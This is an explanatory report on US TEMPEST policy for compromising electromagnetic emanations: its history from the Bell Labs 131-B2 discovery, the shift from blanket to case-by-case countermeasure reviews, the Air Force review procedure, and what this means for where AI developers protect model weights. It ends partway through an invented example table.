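# Risk-based TEMPEST review and the siting of AI data centers

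## What compromising emanations are and which US rules govern them

Electronic equipment such as computers, printers and cipher machines unintentionally radiates weak radio energy while it works and puts small electrical disturbances onto the wiring around it. Most of this is noise, but some of it varies with the data inside the machine, and an eavesdropper with a suitable receiver may be able to recover that data. A compromising emanation is an unintended signal that discloses what the equipment is processing once someone intercepts and analyzes it. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of such signals. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence and helps secure the government's most sensitive systems, chose it as a cover name.

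US practice does not require protection everywhere. A qualified official reviews each facility the rules cover and considers how much of the surrounding ground the occupants control, who is nearby, how threatening the host country is, and what the information is worth. Equipment in the middle of a large guarded estate may need no protection, while the same equipment in a rented office beside a foreign embassy may need a shielded metal room. The choice of site therefore affects how much shielding an operator has to buy, for an AI data center as much as for a cipher room.

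### How a circuit leaks what it is processing

Digital equipment works by switching currents on and off. A changing current creates changing electric and magnetic fields around its conductor, and an abrupt change spreads energy over a wide band of frequencies. Any wire or circuit-board track of a suitable length then acts as an antenna, even if it was not designed as one.

Signals also leave by wire. When a circuit switches, it draws a burst of current from the power supply, so the supply voltage dips and recovers in time with the circuit's work, and this disturbance travels out along the power cable. The fields around the machine also induce currents in nearby metal, such as a data line or a water pipe. Metal that unintentionally carries emanations out of a building is called a fortuitous conductor. NSA's *TEMPEST*, an internal history from 1972 that the agency declassified in 2007, reports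 that radiated signals could reach half a mile or more in some cases, and conducted signals a mile or more. Those figures come from an era of relays and motors and are a poor guide to modern processors.

An emanation is compromising only when something measurable in it, such as the timing or height of a pulse, changes with the data. A fan motor also radiates, but its signal is the same whatever the computer is computing.

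A discovery at Bell Labs during the Second World War alerted the US government to compromising emanations. The Army and Navy were protecting their teletypewriter traffic with a Bell Telephone mixing device, the 131-B2, which combined each character of a message with a character from a one-time tape, a random key used only once. Anyone tapping the line would have found only the enciphered result. But a researcher testing a mixer noticed that a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory each time the machine stepped. When he looked more closely, he found that he could read the original message from the spikes.

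The leak came from the relays. A teletypewriter represents each character by five on-off elements, with a relay for each. Crypto Museum, an online reference on cipher equipment, dates the discovery to 1943 and explains that the five relays did not operate at quite the same instant, so their combined trace revealed the character. The cipher was sound, but the message leaked while the machine was handling it unencrypted, before enciphering it.

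The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit such faint pulses outside a laboratory, and asked for proof. Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet across the road from a Signal Corps cipher center, and recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75 percent of the text. Engineers later tried making all the relays operate together, and by 1955 this had reduced the five small spikes to one. It did not help much, because the size of the single spike still changed with the character and analysts could still read it quickly.

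### Four families of countermeasure

*Background on TEMPEST*, a Congressional Research Service (CRS) memorandum for Senator Ron Wyden, sorts the government's defenses into distance, shielding, filtering and masking (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026).

- Distance keeps interceptors far enough away that the signal reaching them is too weak to use. CRS describes safe zones of many hundreds of feet.
- Shielding blocks the signal with metal, either around the device or around the whole room.
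- Filtering removes the unwanted signal from power and data lines before those lines leave the protected area. CRS defines the word more loosely, as adding to or subtracting from an emanation so that it travels badly through space, but the NSA history reserves it for conducted signals, and that is the more useful sense for anyone planning a building.
- Masking runs many devices at once, so that an interceptor struggles to pick out any single stream.

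From the start, keeping eavesdroppers at a distance has been the easier alternative to redesigning equipment. Bell built a modified mixer with shielding and filters, but it had to practically encapsulate the machine to contain the signals. The casing trapped heat, made maintenance extremely difficult and kept operators from reaching some of the controls. The Signal Corps refused it and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centers. That zone extended only 50 feet from its center, while Bell's engineers had just read the Army's traffic from 80 feet away.

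After the Central Intelligence Agency rediscovered the problem in 1951, an instruction required US signals-intelligence sites to control the area within 200 feet in all directions, run at least ten teletypewriters simultaneously, or obtain a waiver. NSA concedes in its history that the 200-foot figure was "quite arbitrary". It was the largest zone the agency thought most stations could reasonably maintain, and the agency also believed that interception at that range would be exceedingly difficult with the instruments of the day.

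CRS suggests that modern data centers already have much of this protection, because cloud computing runs many machines together, masking one another's emanations, in buildings that are already set apart and hardened. That is plausible, but the memorandum offers no measurements to support it. The masking claim is somewhat doubtful because, although ten teletypewriters carrying different messages hide one another's signals, thousands of processors working in step on a single AI model may not.

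Jaikaran and Benson also mention encryption, which leaves an interceptor with ciphertext. It works well for data in storage or in transit, but processors normally have to decrypt data before computing on it, much as the mixer had to handle plain text. Some techniques can compute on data that stays encrypted, but they require more computation.

### The governing documents

Two bodies write most of the rules that matter for siting. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) is an interagency committee that sets security policy for the government's most sensitive information systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets standards for the buildings in which intelligence agencies and their contractors work. Their main documents are these:

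- CNSSP 300, *National Policy on Control of Compromising Emanations* (April 2004, since amended), sets the overall policy.
- CNSSI 7000, *TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities* (May 2004, since amended), sets the procedure for deciding what protection a particular facility needs.
- Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, requires every such facility, or SCIF, to meet uniform security requirements. A SCIF is a room or building accredited for the most closely held US intelligence.
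- The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) turn ICD 705 into construction detail, from walls and ducts to alarms, and include a TEMPEST checklist.

Anyone can read ICD 705 and its technical specifications. They list protection against compromising emanations among their purposes, but they are not a manual for it. In 2012 the editors even took the references to "inspectable space" out of the TEMPEST checklist, at the request of the government's TEMPEST Advisory Group. (Inspectable space is the area around equipment in which interception is impractical, or in which someone has legal authority to find and remove an interceptor.)

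The texts of the two CNSS documents do not seem to be public. Their titles and dates appear in STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), a copy of a defense security checklist, and CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025) also lists CNSSP 300. CRS reports that the technical specifications for controlling TEMPEST risks are not public either. In 2012 the CNSS was telling businesses and the press to request any document marked For Official Use Only through NSA's Freedom of Information office.

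The best substitute for CNSSI 7000 is its predecessor, *TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities* (1993), issued by NSTISSC, the committee that later became the CNSS. NSA released a redacted copy after a request and an appeal. Long passages are missing, including most of the criteria for rating how dangerous a location is, but the remaining text shows how the review system works. A Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority (CTTA), a government employee with set training and experience, must conduct or validate every countermeasure review. The review may conclude that no countermeasure is needed. If one is needed, the CTTA recommends the most cost-effective one that will keep compromising emanations within the inspectable space.

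Lower-level documents confirm that agencies adopted this approach. An order of the FAA, the civil aviation regulator, allows countermeasures only when a review under the 1993 instruction has shown they are needed. The U.S. Air Force's *Emission Security*, a publicly releasable instruction, aligns the service and its contractors with CNSSP 300. Jaikaran and Benson nevertheless report finding no information about uniform TEMPEST policies across the federal government. They trace the national policy to a 1981 document with the same title as CNSSP 300 but do not discuss CNSSP 300 itself. Most likely, a common policy exists, but outsiders cannot see how consistently agencies apply it.

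The rules are also changing. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026), a trade article by a facilities security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, reports that a January 2025 memorandum from the Director of National Intelligence requires all SCIFs in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, goes much further, saying that ODNI rewrote the directive itself in 2025 to require radio-frequency shielding built into the walls, ceilings and doors of SCIFs.

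If the law firm is right, the intelligence community has moved some way back toward protecting every room regardless of its surroundings. Under the 2020 specifications, by contrast, an accrediting official assesses the threats to each proposed SCIF and can approve alternatives to a standard if they protect as well. Fisher's narrower account is that old rooms face a deadline to meet an existing standard, and it looks safer to rely on until an official text settles the matter. The alert also treats TEMPEST as an acronym, while NSA calls it a cover name, which is a small reason to be wary of the alert's technical detail.

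In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) rescinded National Security Directive 42, the 1990 directive from which the CNSS drew its authority, and set out a new structure of authorities for national security systems. The defense checklist from the same month still cites CNSSP 300 and CNSSI 7000. Anyone relying on either document should check its standing under the new memorandum.

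### Why a company's model weights normally fall outside

All of the CNSS rules depend on the legal category of "national security system", which means a federal information system, run by an agency or its contractor, that handles classified information or serves defined intelligence and military functions. The 1993 instruction applies to federal departments and agencies and to those acting for them, including contractors, consultants and licensees. These rules do not cover a private company working for itself with its own unclassified data.

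That leaves out most of what AI developers want to protect. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds a copy can run the model without repeating the training. They may be worth billions of dollars, and a foreign government may want them badly. But no CTTA has a duty to review the building that holds them unless an agency classifies them or has the company run them on its behalf in a national security system. In the places abroad that it rates most dangerous, the NSTISSC instruction requires officials to review even equipment that processes only unclassified information, but the equipment still has to belong to the government or to someone working for it.

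Outside government, the protection of model weights is usually judged by five security levels that RAND, a US research organization, set out in 2024. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs. SL2 should stop most professional attackers making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort, and SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the leading state hacking organizations. SL5, now the subject of a draft standard, is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

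Emanations matter mainly near the top of that scale. As Jaikaran and Benson point out, ordinary cyberattacks succeed so often that attackers rarely need an indirect method. An attacker who can copy model weights over the network has little reason to collect emanations. A state has more reason to do so if it cannot get in through the network, or if it must avoid being caught, since passive listening leaves no malware for a defender to find. CRS adds that the equipment for detecting emanations is easy to acquire, but that much less is understood about how much skill an attack takes and how far published demonstrations apply to real targets.

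In a March 4 letter, Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to assess the threat that compromising emanations pose to the private sector as well as to government (Wyden, 2026). They warned that adversaries could exploit these emanations to steal strategically important technologies from US companies.

For now, a company deciding where to run a valuable model has to judge for itself when a site needs protection against compromising emanations and how the choice of site changes that need, as a CTTA does for the government. Even if the machines are identical in every candidate building, the sites may differ in how close a stranger can get to the machines, which pipes and cables leave the property, and who has the legal power to search a suspicious van.

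## Why the United States replaced blanket requirements with case-by-case review

Until the mid-1980s, many US military offices bought specially protected equipment to process classified information, regardless of location, and some required their contractors to do the same. The government switched to reviewing each facility because the equipment was expensive and officials saw little sign that anyone was intercepting emanations inside the United States. The cost is fairly easy to document, but it is harder to judge whether interception was rare, because an eavesdropper who only listens leaves no trace.

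### Protection by default

The policy behind the spending was a directive that the National Communications Security Committee, a forerunner of the CNSS, issued on 16 January 1981. It told federal agencies to protect classified information against compromising emanations, according to *DOD TEMPEST Protection* (1986), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), as Congress's auditor was then called. Procedures for determining what a particular US facility needed came only in January 1984, in a secret instruction known as NACSI 5004. The Defense Department had last updated its own TEMPEST regulation in 1968.

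*TEMPEST Low Emission Controlled Design* (Gabrielson, 2002), a set of course slides by a TEMPEST engineer, gives the best clue to why protection had become automatic. According to the slides, for its first 25 years the program was based on the existence of a vulnerability, while data on the threat were scarce. A vulnerability is a signal that someone could read, and a threat is someone with the means and the wish to read it. Engineers can establish a vulnerability with laboratory tests, as Bell's did on Varick Street, but establishing a threat requires intelligence about foreign governments. Because nearly every machine leaks something, a rule based only on vulnerability would require protection for nearly all of them.

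US security planners generally had the same habit. "Approaching the Next Century," the opening chapter of the Joint Security Commission's 1994 report, says that planners had assumed an all-knowing Soviet enemy, worked from worst cases, and treated cost as secondary.

Blanket requirements became harder to afford as the program grew. According to Gabrielson, the program originally covered only cipher and telecommunications equipment, but by the 1980s the services were also buying protected word processors and computers. In 1983, as costs climbed, General Richard Stilwell, the deputy undersecretary of defense for policy, asked TEMPEST specialists to review the national policy in light of the apparently minimal threat at home.

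Stilwell acted without waiting for a new policy. In a one-page Department of Defense memorandum of 3 December 1984, *TEMPEST Countermeasures Applied to Industry*, he complained that countermeasures at contractors' plants often went far beyond what national policy required. Contractors were no longer to apply any countermeasures to Confidential information, the lowest of the three classification levels. For Secret information, the next level, they could apply them only if someone showed a "clear and compelling requirement" and an accredited TEMPEST authority found the measures necessary under NACSI 5004. A second memorandum in May 1985 extended the policy to the military services.

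### What the auditors found in 1986

In September 1984 Representative Glenn English, who chaired a House subcommittee on government information, asked GAO to review how well the Defense Department was following national policy. GAO visited 23 department offices and installations and 23 contractor facilities. It left out overseas sites and the closely held intelligence that SCIFs protect. It also chose sites partly because of industry complaints, so its findings identify problems but don't reliably show how common they were.

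Many of the officials who were supposed to use the new procedures had not received them or were not following them. Of ten Air Force TEMPEST officers whom GAO visited, two had no copy of NACSI 5004 more than a year after its release, and four of the other eight were still following older, stricter guidance. At four Air Force locations, officers required approved equipment for all classified data processing without first evaluating the need. The Navy had not sent the instruction to its field commands. Army headquarters considered it too general for field use and declined to distribute it. Some Army field officers obtained it anyway, and one wrote to a headquarters command that it was "an excellent money-saving document".

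Some evidence supported him. One contractor that had planned two shielded enclosures evaluated the site and used cheaper measures instead, saving an estimated $800,000. Another contractor objected when an Air Force program office told it to build an enclosure. A TEMPEST specialist then evaluated the site and found that measures costing about $90,000, less than a fifth of the enclosure's price, would protect it adequately. Air Force auditors also found that two bases had spent roughly $125,000 on word processors with protection that nobody had shown they needed.

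Nobody knew the total cost of TEMPEST because it had no budget line of its own. The Air Force estimated that protection added about 25 percent to the price of equipment, while industry sources told GAO that it could more than double the price. GAO made no department-wide estimate of its own. It cited *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), in which the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices estimated the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Gabrielson calls this body the Stilwell Commission. The individual cases are firmer evidence of waste than this total, the best-known figure for the cost of the old practice, because the total comes from a group associated with the official who was already trying to end that practice.

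GAO found too little protection as well as too much. The Air Force auditors had reviewed 214 contractor systems and found that most were processing classified information without the required TEMPEST inspections. Contracting officers were responsible for deciding what protection a plant needed, but they often assumed that the Defense Investigative Service, which inspected contractors' security, would do it. The service could not disapprove a system for failing TEMPEST requirements. Most of its inspectors lacked the expertise to test a system, and inspectors often checked only that the contractor had written a plan. Two contractors had gone without countermeasures because they thought the government should pay for them.

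GAO recommended that the Department of Defense evaluate each case before buying countermeasures, issue its overdue rules promptly, and consider putting one office in charge of industry's compliance. It could not estimate the savings. Defense officials generally agreed with the recommendations in informal discussions but objected to the choice of office. GAO's web page for the review later listed all three recommendations as implemented. A classified directive of 23 February 1990 provided for evaluation before countermeasures, with a dollar threshold, and made the head of the Defense Investigative Service responsible for monitoring the industrial program. The department still did not accept the service as the single responsible organization, and GAO warned that requirements could continue to vary between the department's components.

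### The policies of 1988 and 1993

In October 1988 the government issued a new national policy, NTISSP 300, and an instruction for applying it, NTISSI 7000. As Gabrielson describes them, the policy made countermeasures proportionate to the threat, assigned NSA to supply threat data and training, and required specialists, the CTTAs, to approve countermeasures. The instruction merged the separate procedures for US and overseas facilities and offered six alternative kinds of protection.

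Gabrielson notes that the earlier instructions had already let officials choose countermeasures with an algorithm that included an estimate of the threat. But GAO's visits showed that this sensible method had little effect while each command could ignore it. The main advance of 1988 was probably to assign the judgment to people with a defined qualification.

Gabrielson reports, without giving figures, that many US facilities then needed few or no countermeasures, that domestic costs fell significantly, and that protection abroad received more emphasis. As a side effect, he says, manufacturers' sales dropped and smaller production runs raised the cost of each unit, which matters to anyone buying protected equipment today.

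On 29 November 1993 the NSTISSC replaced the 1988 instruction with a new one, which is now public in redacted form. The new instruction required each CTTA to record its reviews and recommendations, including the estimated cost of carrying them out. This made it possible to add up the spending that GAO had been unable to total.

### The Joint Security Commission

The Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence had by then set up the Joint Security Commission to review security more widely and find a system that gave adequate protection while being simpler, more uniform and cheaper. The commission first met in June 1993 and delivered its report, *Redefining Security* (Joint Security Commission, 1994), on 28 February 1994, three months after the new TEMPEST instruction.

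The commission proposed to make security decisions by risk management. Officials first assess the value of what they are protecting, including its value to an adversary, and identify who threatens it. They then look for its weaknesses and list possible countermeasures with their costs. Finally, they decide how large the risk is and what to do about it. The commission thought planners most often skipped getting a specific, current assessment of the threat, and that without one they tended to assume the worst case.

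The commission cited TEMPEST as one of its prime examples of excess. It reported that protected computers normally cost twice the usual price, and that some sites had two or three overlapping kinds of protection that nobody had weighed against the cost or the threat. A manager at a large aerospace company told the commission about two secret US programs in one building that each demanded complete separation and TEMPEST protection. Renovation costs rose from $1.5 million to $3 million to prevent the programs from picking up each other's emanations, even though both worked for the same government.

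The commission also described a 1991 report by the Central Intelligence Agency's inspector general, which called for a review of domestic TEMPEST requirements based on threat. The outcome suggested that hundreds of millions of dollars had been spent guarding against something very unlikely to happen. That sum is not the same as the 1985 estimate, which covered only the Defense Department in a single year. Intelligence agencies then began cutting their domestic requirements, and many were issuing waivers by 1994.

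The commissioners concluded that the domestic threat was minimal, though they wanted an active program overseas. They were not satisfied with the new instruction because it set no standard for judging a facility, and they expected it to lead to inconsistent decisions and continued expense. They recommended that agencies use TEMPEST countermeasures inside the United States only in response to specific threat data and with the authorization of the department or agency's most senior official. They still thought it prudent to make spot checks and to consider emanations when reviewing the most sensitive facilities.

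From the documents, the change seems to have begun over cost and gone further after the Soviet Union broke up. Stilwell asked for his review in 1983, GAO reported in 1986 and the threat-based national policy dates from 1988, all before the breakup. The commission also gives some support to the end of the Cold War as a cause, pointing to shrinking national security budgets and to threats that had become more diffuse than when the Soviet Union dominated planning.

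The current regulation, 32 CFR 2001.51 (*Technical security*), makes agency heads responsible for determining, from risk management factors, which technical countermeasures they need to detect or deter the exploitation of classified information. It names TEMPEST among these countermeasures, which agency heads may then apply in accordance with the 1993 instruction. This is the level of responsibility the commission wanted, but the regulation omits the commission's demand for specific threat data before any domestic use. The defense checklist that STIG Viewer reproduces, dated June 2026, still distinguishes between home and abroad, applying TEMPEST considerations to every location outside the continental United States but only to selected ones inside it.

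### How much the lack of known attacks proves

The argument for relaxing the rules was that they were certain to cost money, while nobody could show that the attack they guarded against was happening in the United States. According to the commission, the agencies granting waivers also reasoned that a foreign government would hesitate to run such an operation in a country it did not control, because the work took great expertise, a position close to the target and considerable time. The commission also wrote that an attacker could use off-the-shelf equipment, which is consistent with that reasoning if receivers are cheap but few people have the skill to use them.

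The victim of a passive interception would not normally notice it. Suppose, for illustration, that the government had a 1 percent chance of learning about each successful interception. After 50 of them, there would still be about a 60 percent chance that it had learned of none (0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times is roughly 0.6). A lack of known cases would therefore be weak evidence that attacks were rare. The government might hear of some through a defector or by watching foreign agents, but nobody outside it can tell how likely that was.

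Hidden microphones are a useful comparison because search teams can find them. The commission cited a classified study of 40 years of searches, which had turned up few bugs inside the United States. If searchers had even a one-in-ten chance of finding each bug, they would have had only about a half-percent chance of finding none of 50, so the small number found is evidence that few were planted. It is also some indirect evidence about the interception of emanations, since an intelligence service reluctant to plant microphones in America may be reluctant to set up receivers there too. But a receiver in a rented room across the street requires no break-in, so a cautious service might prefer it.

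Some agencies kept their domestic requirements and told the commission that these discouraged attempts to intercept emanations. If they were right, the old rules may have been partly responsible for the apparent lack of attempts that reformers cited as a reason to drop them. GAO's findings weaken this explanation somewhat. Many contractors had been processing classified information without any TEMPEST evaluation, so a foreign service looking for unprotected targets could probably have found some, though it is unknown whether one did.

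A September 1995 memorandum to holders of the NSTISSC instruction reported that NSA had compiled a list of countries with hostile intentions toward US interests that were "known to exploit compromising emanations". It was unclear whether those countries would make the effort to do so in the United States.

Foreign intelligence services had easier ways to get the same secrets. The commission found that the great majority of past compromises involved insiders with authorized access, and that many American spies of the 1980s had volunteered. A foreign service that receives documents from a willing employee has little reason to spend weeks recovering fragments of them from radio emissions. This is a much stronger argument for relaxing the requirements than the lack of known interceptions, because it holds even if some interceptions went unnoticed.

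This argument has limits. The commission could count only the compromises it knew about, and a distant receiver is less likely to be discovered than an insider. A foreign intelligence service also cannot choose where its volunteer spies work. And the argument holds only while the service has an easier way to get the information, through an employee or a network.

The number of facilities also mattered. The Defense Department had authorized more than 12,000 contractor facilities to handle classified material. Many of them probably held little that would justify a foreign intelligence operation, so most of the money spent under a blanket rule went to facilities that were unlikely targets. An AI developer may keep its most valuable weights at a handful of sites. It would have to pay for protection only at those sites, and a single theft could cost it far more than most of those contractors had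 to lose, although shielding a data hall is a much bigger job than shielding a room of word processors.

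## How a countermeasure review is carried out

The 1993 instruction specifies who is responsible for a countermeasure review and what the reviewer must consider, and agencies write their own procedures. The most detailed public procedure is in the U.S. Air Force's *Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (2001), a 188-page manual for the staff who conduct them. The manual and its accompanying Air Force instructions date from 1998 to 2009, so current practice may differ in detail.

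In the Air Force, the steps run in this order:

1. An organization that plans to process classified information tells the security office at its base.
2. The security office makes an assessment, which is a desk exercise to decide whether the site needs a full review.
3. If it does, the office evaluates the facility and selects countermeasures, or finds that none are needed.
4. The CTTA validates the result.
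5. The organization installs whatever the review requires.
6. The security office inspects the installation and certifies the system.
7. The office reassesses the site from time to time.

Processing classified information without going through these steps counts as a reportable security incident, unless the organization has a waiver.

### What triggers a review

Under the NSTISSC instruction, whether a facility gets a review depends on its location and the classification of the information it processes. Outside the United States, officials rate each location as a high, medium or low threat. In high-threat locations, they review equipment at every classification level, including unclassified. In medium-threat locations, they may not apply countermeasures to a facility that processes only unclassified information. In low-threat locations, they review any facility that processes Top Secret information,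 but they review one that processes Secret information only if it meets a further condition, such as being within 200 meters of something belonging to a listed country (what that is is redacted in the released copy).

Inside the United States, processing Top Secret information is one ground for review. The conditions for Secret information are blacked out. However, the correction sheet that came with NSA's 1995 list of countries substituted that list for an FBI one throughout the instruction, including in the first hidden condition for domestic Secret facilities. That condition therefore probably concerns closeness to a listed country's premises, as the matching condition abroad does, though the distance could be different. The second hidden condition ends with a reference to someone other than a federal agency or its agents, so it may concern outsiders who share the building or the system.

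The Air Force does not publish its own criteria either. Its staff use a companion manual, *Emission Security Assessments*, to decide whether a site needs a review, and that manual is classified Secret.

The review starts more simply for a SCIF. Anyone seeking accreditation for one must state whether it will process classified information electronically and, if so, fill in the TEMPEST checklist in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center specifications.

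A 1998 U.S. Air Force instruction required an assessment before anyone began designing a facility or buying systems for it. By 2005 the Air Force wanted users to call the security office even earlier, before they selected the building or room. An organization that signs a lease before making that call may have given up the cheapest countermeasure, which is to choose a different room.

### Who conducts the review

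To qualify as a CTTA, a government employee needs three continuous years of technical experience with TEMPEST, including at least one year evaluating working facilities and recommending countermeasures. Candidates must also complete approved training on the technical threat, a course on applying countermeasures, and further technical training. An agency head may waive the technical training after consulting the National Manager, a role held by the director of NSA. The U.S. Air Force added in its 2007 instruction that nobody may waive the experience requirement or the threat training.

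A company cannot appoint its own CTTA, because a CTTA has to be a government employee. The company can still do much of the work, since a CTTA may validate a review instead of conducting it. In the Air Force, staff at each base conduct the reviews, and a CTTA at a central headquarters validates them. The Air Force says it double-checks reviews this way because some countermeasures and some facilities are expensive. Its intelligence agency nominates a different CTTA for SCIFs.

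Under the NSTISSC's rules, the CTTA recommends a countermeasure, and a "decision authority" chosen by the head of the department or agency decides what to do about it. Presumably this is so that the person who pays for the protection also weighs it against the agency's other needs. The Air Force gives its CTTA more power. The official who approves an ordinary classified system for use can excuse it from a countermeasure against its own emanations for a year at a time, but only a CTTA can excuse it permanently.

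### The six factors

Annex B of the 1993 instruction lists six factors that every review must consider at a minimum:

- Location. Part of this entry is blacked out, but the Air Force manual has a nearly identical list and supplies what seems to be missing. The reviewer considers where the facility is and how close it is to premises of countries that exploit emanations, or of other countries that could pose a technical threat.
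- Volume. The reviewer counts the pages, messages or screens processed at each level of classification, and works out what share of the total each level represents.
- Sensitivity. Some information belongs to a specially controlled category, such as nuclear weapons data or the intelligence that SCIFs protect. Such information makes the facility a likelier target.
- Perishability. Strategic information may stay valuable for years and tactical information for only a short time. The Air Force tells reviewers to be more conservative when the value lasts.
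- Physical control. This covers guards, badges, alarms and supervision of cleaners, repair crews and vending-machine staff. It also covers who controls the parking areas and other nearby ground, and what authority exists to inspect or remove someone who might be intercepting signals.
- Equipment. The reviewer considers how strongly the machines radiate, using typical figures for that kind of machine or actual test results, including any tests already made at the site.

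Neither the instruction nor the manual weights these factors or combines them into a score. The legible text of Annex B also omits how much the building weakens radio signals and whether fortuitous conductors run near the equipment, both of which the Air Force counts among the main influences on interception.

The seven-page SCIF checklist is the best public guide to what a reviewer wants to know about a building. Applicants describe the construction of the walls, floor and ceiling, and any windows. They trace every metal path that leaves the SCIF, including telephone and alarm lines, power cables, air ducts and water pipes. For each copper signal line, they state where it goes, what it connects to and whether it has a filter. They must also say whether power comes from a host country or from a generator under US control.

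Applicants also submit maps. A site with a single occupant and round-the-clock guards reports the distance in meters from the building to its boundary in each compass direction. A SCIF outside any controlled area instead reports the distance to the nearest edge of its inspectable space. (The editors removed the term "inspectable space" from the checklist in 2012, but evidently either missed this reference or restored it later.) Every applicant marks any area within 100 meters that foreign nationals occupy or foreign companies control and that SCIF staff cannot readily enter. In a multi-story building that the US government does not entirely control, applicants must also identify who occupies the rest of their floor and the floors above and below. This requirement also covers buildings run by the General Services Administration, the government's landlord.

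These questions are mostly about location, physical control and equipment. Only one short entry, at the end, covers volume, and none covers perishability. NAVFAC Far East, the Navy's construction office for that region, lists a July 2021 edition of the specifications, so some questions may have changed since the 2020 version.

### From finding to recommendation

Under the 1993 instruction, a required review does not mean that countermeasures are required. If the CTTA does recommend a measure, the instruction requires it to be the most cost-effective one that contains the emanations within the inspectable space.

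Under the cost-effectiveness rule, a measure must contain the emanations before its price matters, so a cheap measure that only partly contains them does not qualify. A CTTA also cannot recommend a shielded room for extra reassurance if a filter would be enough. The rule does not require the CTTA to compare the cost of protection with the value of the information. That comparison can happen in the rules for triggering a review, in the decision authority's response, or in a request for a waiver.

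Under the Air Force manual that applies the rule, a reviewer looks up how much inspectable space the equipment needs and measures how much the facility has. The manual sorts the available space into bands of less than 20 meters, 20 to 100 meters, and more than 100 meters. It also sorts equipment by the space it needs, from one meter for machines with the best rating to between 20 and 100 meters for the worst category, which includes machines with no rating. If the equipment needs more space than the facility has, the manual warns of possible "serious TEMPEST hazards" and the case goes to the CTTA, who examines test results for the equipment and the building.

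Signals that escape along wires and pipes get separate treatment. Each combination of equipment and space has its own list of countermeasures, some marked as required. The reviewer starts with the required ones and must "look for a reason not to select" each, considering what an attack would cost the adversary, how likely the adversary would be to get caught, and how the measure would affect the user's work. The reviewer must explain in writing any decision to drop a required measure or add an optional one, and must also identify a threat that justifies each addition.

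This freedom seems to conflict with another passage in the manual, which forbids anyone in the Air Force to accept further risk from emanations because national officials have already accepted as much as they are willing to. The manual reconciles the two by treating containment as the fixed requirement, so a reviewer who drops a filter accepts no further risk, provided the reviewer is right that the emanations will remain contained without it.

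Many countermeasures are much simpler than a shielded room. For example, the manual requires a gap of 2 to 10 meters between a radio transmitter and equipment that handles unencrypted classified information, depending on how strongly the equipment radiates. The two must also run on separate electrical circuits, unless one of them has power-line filters. If the transmitter's control line is optical fiber, the line itself needs no separation.

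Reviewers estimate the cost of each countermeasure they select, then consider whether the whole package is reasonable, practical and cost-effective. Under the 2005 instruction, estimates from the Air Force's engineering command include only the added cost of protection, not the cost of anything good engineering would have required anyway. This makes sense for deciding whether to buy a measure, but a low TEMPEST estimate may reflect an ordinary building design that was already expensive.

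At least one service has moved away from judging each new room separately. NAVFAC Far East (2024) lists a January 2023 Navy directive whose title refers to mandatory radio-frequency countermeasures for all new Navy SCIFs. If the directive does what its title suggests, reviewers of a new Navy SCIF can add to the required protection but cannot decide that the room needs none.

### Inspection, waivers and reassessment

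After the user installs the countermeasures, the base security office inspects them. The user has to correct any deficiency or obtain a waiver before processing classified information. A temporary waiver lasts one year, and the Air Force allows two renewals if the user is actively working to fix the problem. After three years the system loses its interim approval to operate. The grounds for a permanent waiver include a very small volume of classified information, a low classification and a disproportionate cost. Moving the equipment cancels either kind of waiver.

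Findings also go out of date. Under the 2007 instruction, the security office must confirm the equipment, location and classification every year, and reassess the site at least every three years and whenever the threat or the classification changes. Under the 2001 manual, reviewers must redo their work whenever the inspectable space shrinks or expands. A new neighbor or the sale of a parking lot can therefore reopen a review even if the computers haven't changed.

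The Defense Department checklist of June 2026, which STIG Viewer reproduces, has an inspector first determine from the location and classification whether TEMPEST requirements apply. The checklist covers selected US locations but does not name them. Where the requirements apply, the inspector asks for the assessment, verifies that a CTTA conducted it, and checks whether the site has implemented the required countermeasures.

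The inspector checks whether the review happened. An inspector may pass a site whose Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority found no need for protection, and the checklist has no test of whether that conclusion was sound. In theaters of military operations, a regional command may have assessed many units together, and the inspector then looks mainly for evidence that somebody considered and documented the risk. The checklist rates a failure to implement required countermeasures as medium severity.

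### What a contractor may have to do

A contractor's obligations depend largely on its government customer. Under a provision on *Compromising emanations* in the Defense Department's purchasing rules, the office that needs the work must tell the contracting officer which protections to require. The office also supplies the rules for marking, inspecting and accepting the equipment, and a date through which the accreditation is considered current. If the office specifies a national TEMPEST standard, the contractor has a definite requirement to price and build to.

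The Air Force applies its program to contractors "doing business as the Air Force" who use systems to process classified information. The base that a contract supports reviews and approves the countermeasures for the contractor's facility and sends a copy to its parent command, which may agree or object. This gives the contractor someone to ask, which many of the companies GAO visited in the 1980s seem to have lacked.

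The June 2026 checklist also cites 32 CFR 117, the federal rule on how contractors protect classified information, but does not explain what the rule requires them to do about emanations. A contractor should therefore get any TEMPEST requirement in writing from its customer and should not assume that a general duty to protect classified information includes a duty to buy shielding.

### An invented example

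The following case is invented, including its prices and test results. It uses the distances in the Air Force's 2001 manual.

An engineering firm has an Air Force contract to analyze aircraft maintenance records. Its staff process Secret data on twelve ordinary desktop computers in a single-story building 120 meters from the site's fence in every direction. Suppose the Air Force's unpublished criteria call for a review.

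| Factor | Facts about the office | Bearing on the review |
|---|---|---|
| Location | An industrial park in the Midwest, with no foreign government premises for many miles | Little reason to expect a listening post |
| Volume | About 200 Secret pages a day, a fifth of all pages | Enough to interest a patient collector |
| Sensitivity | Secret, outside any special category | A less likely target than intelligence or nuclear data |
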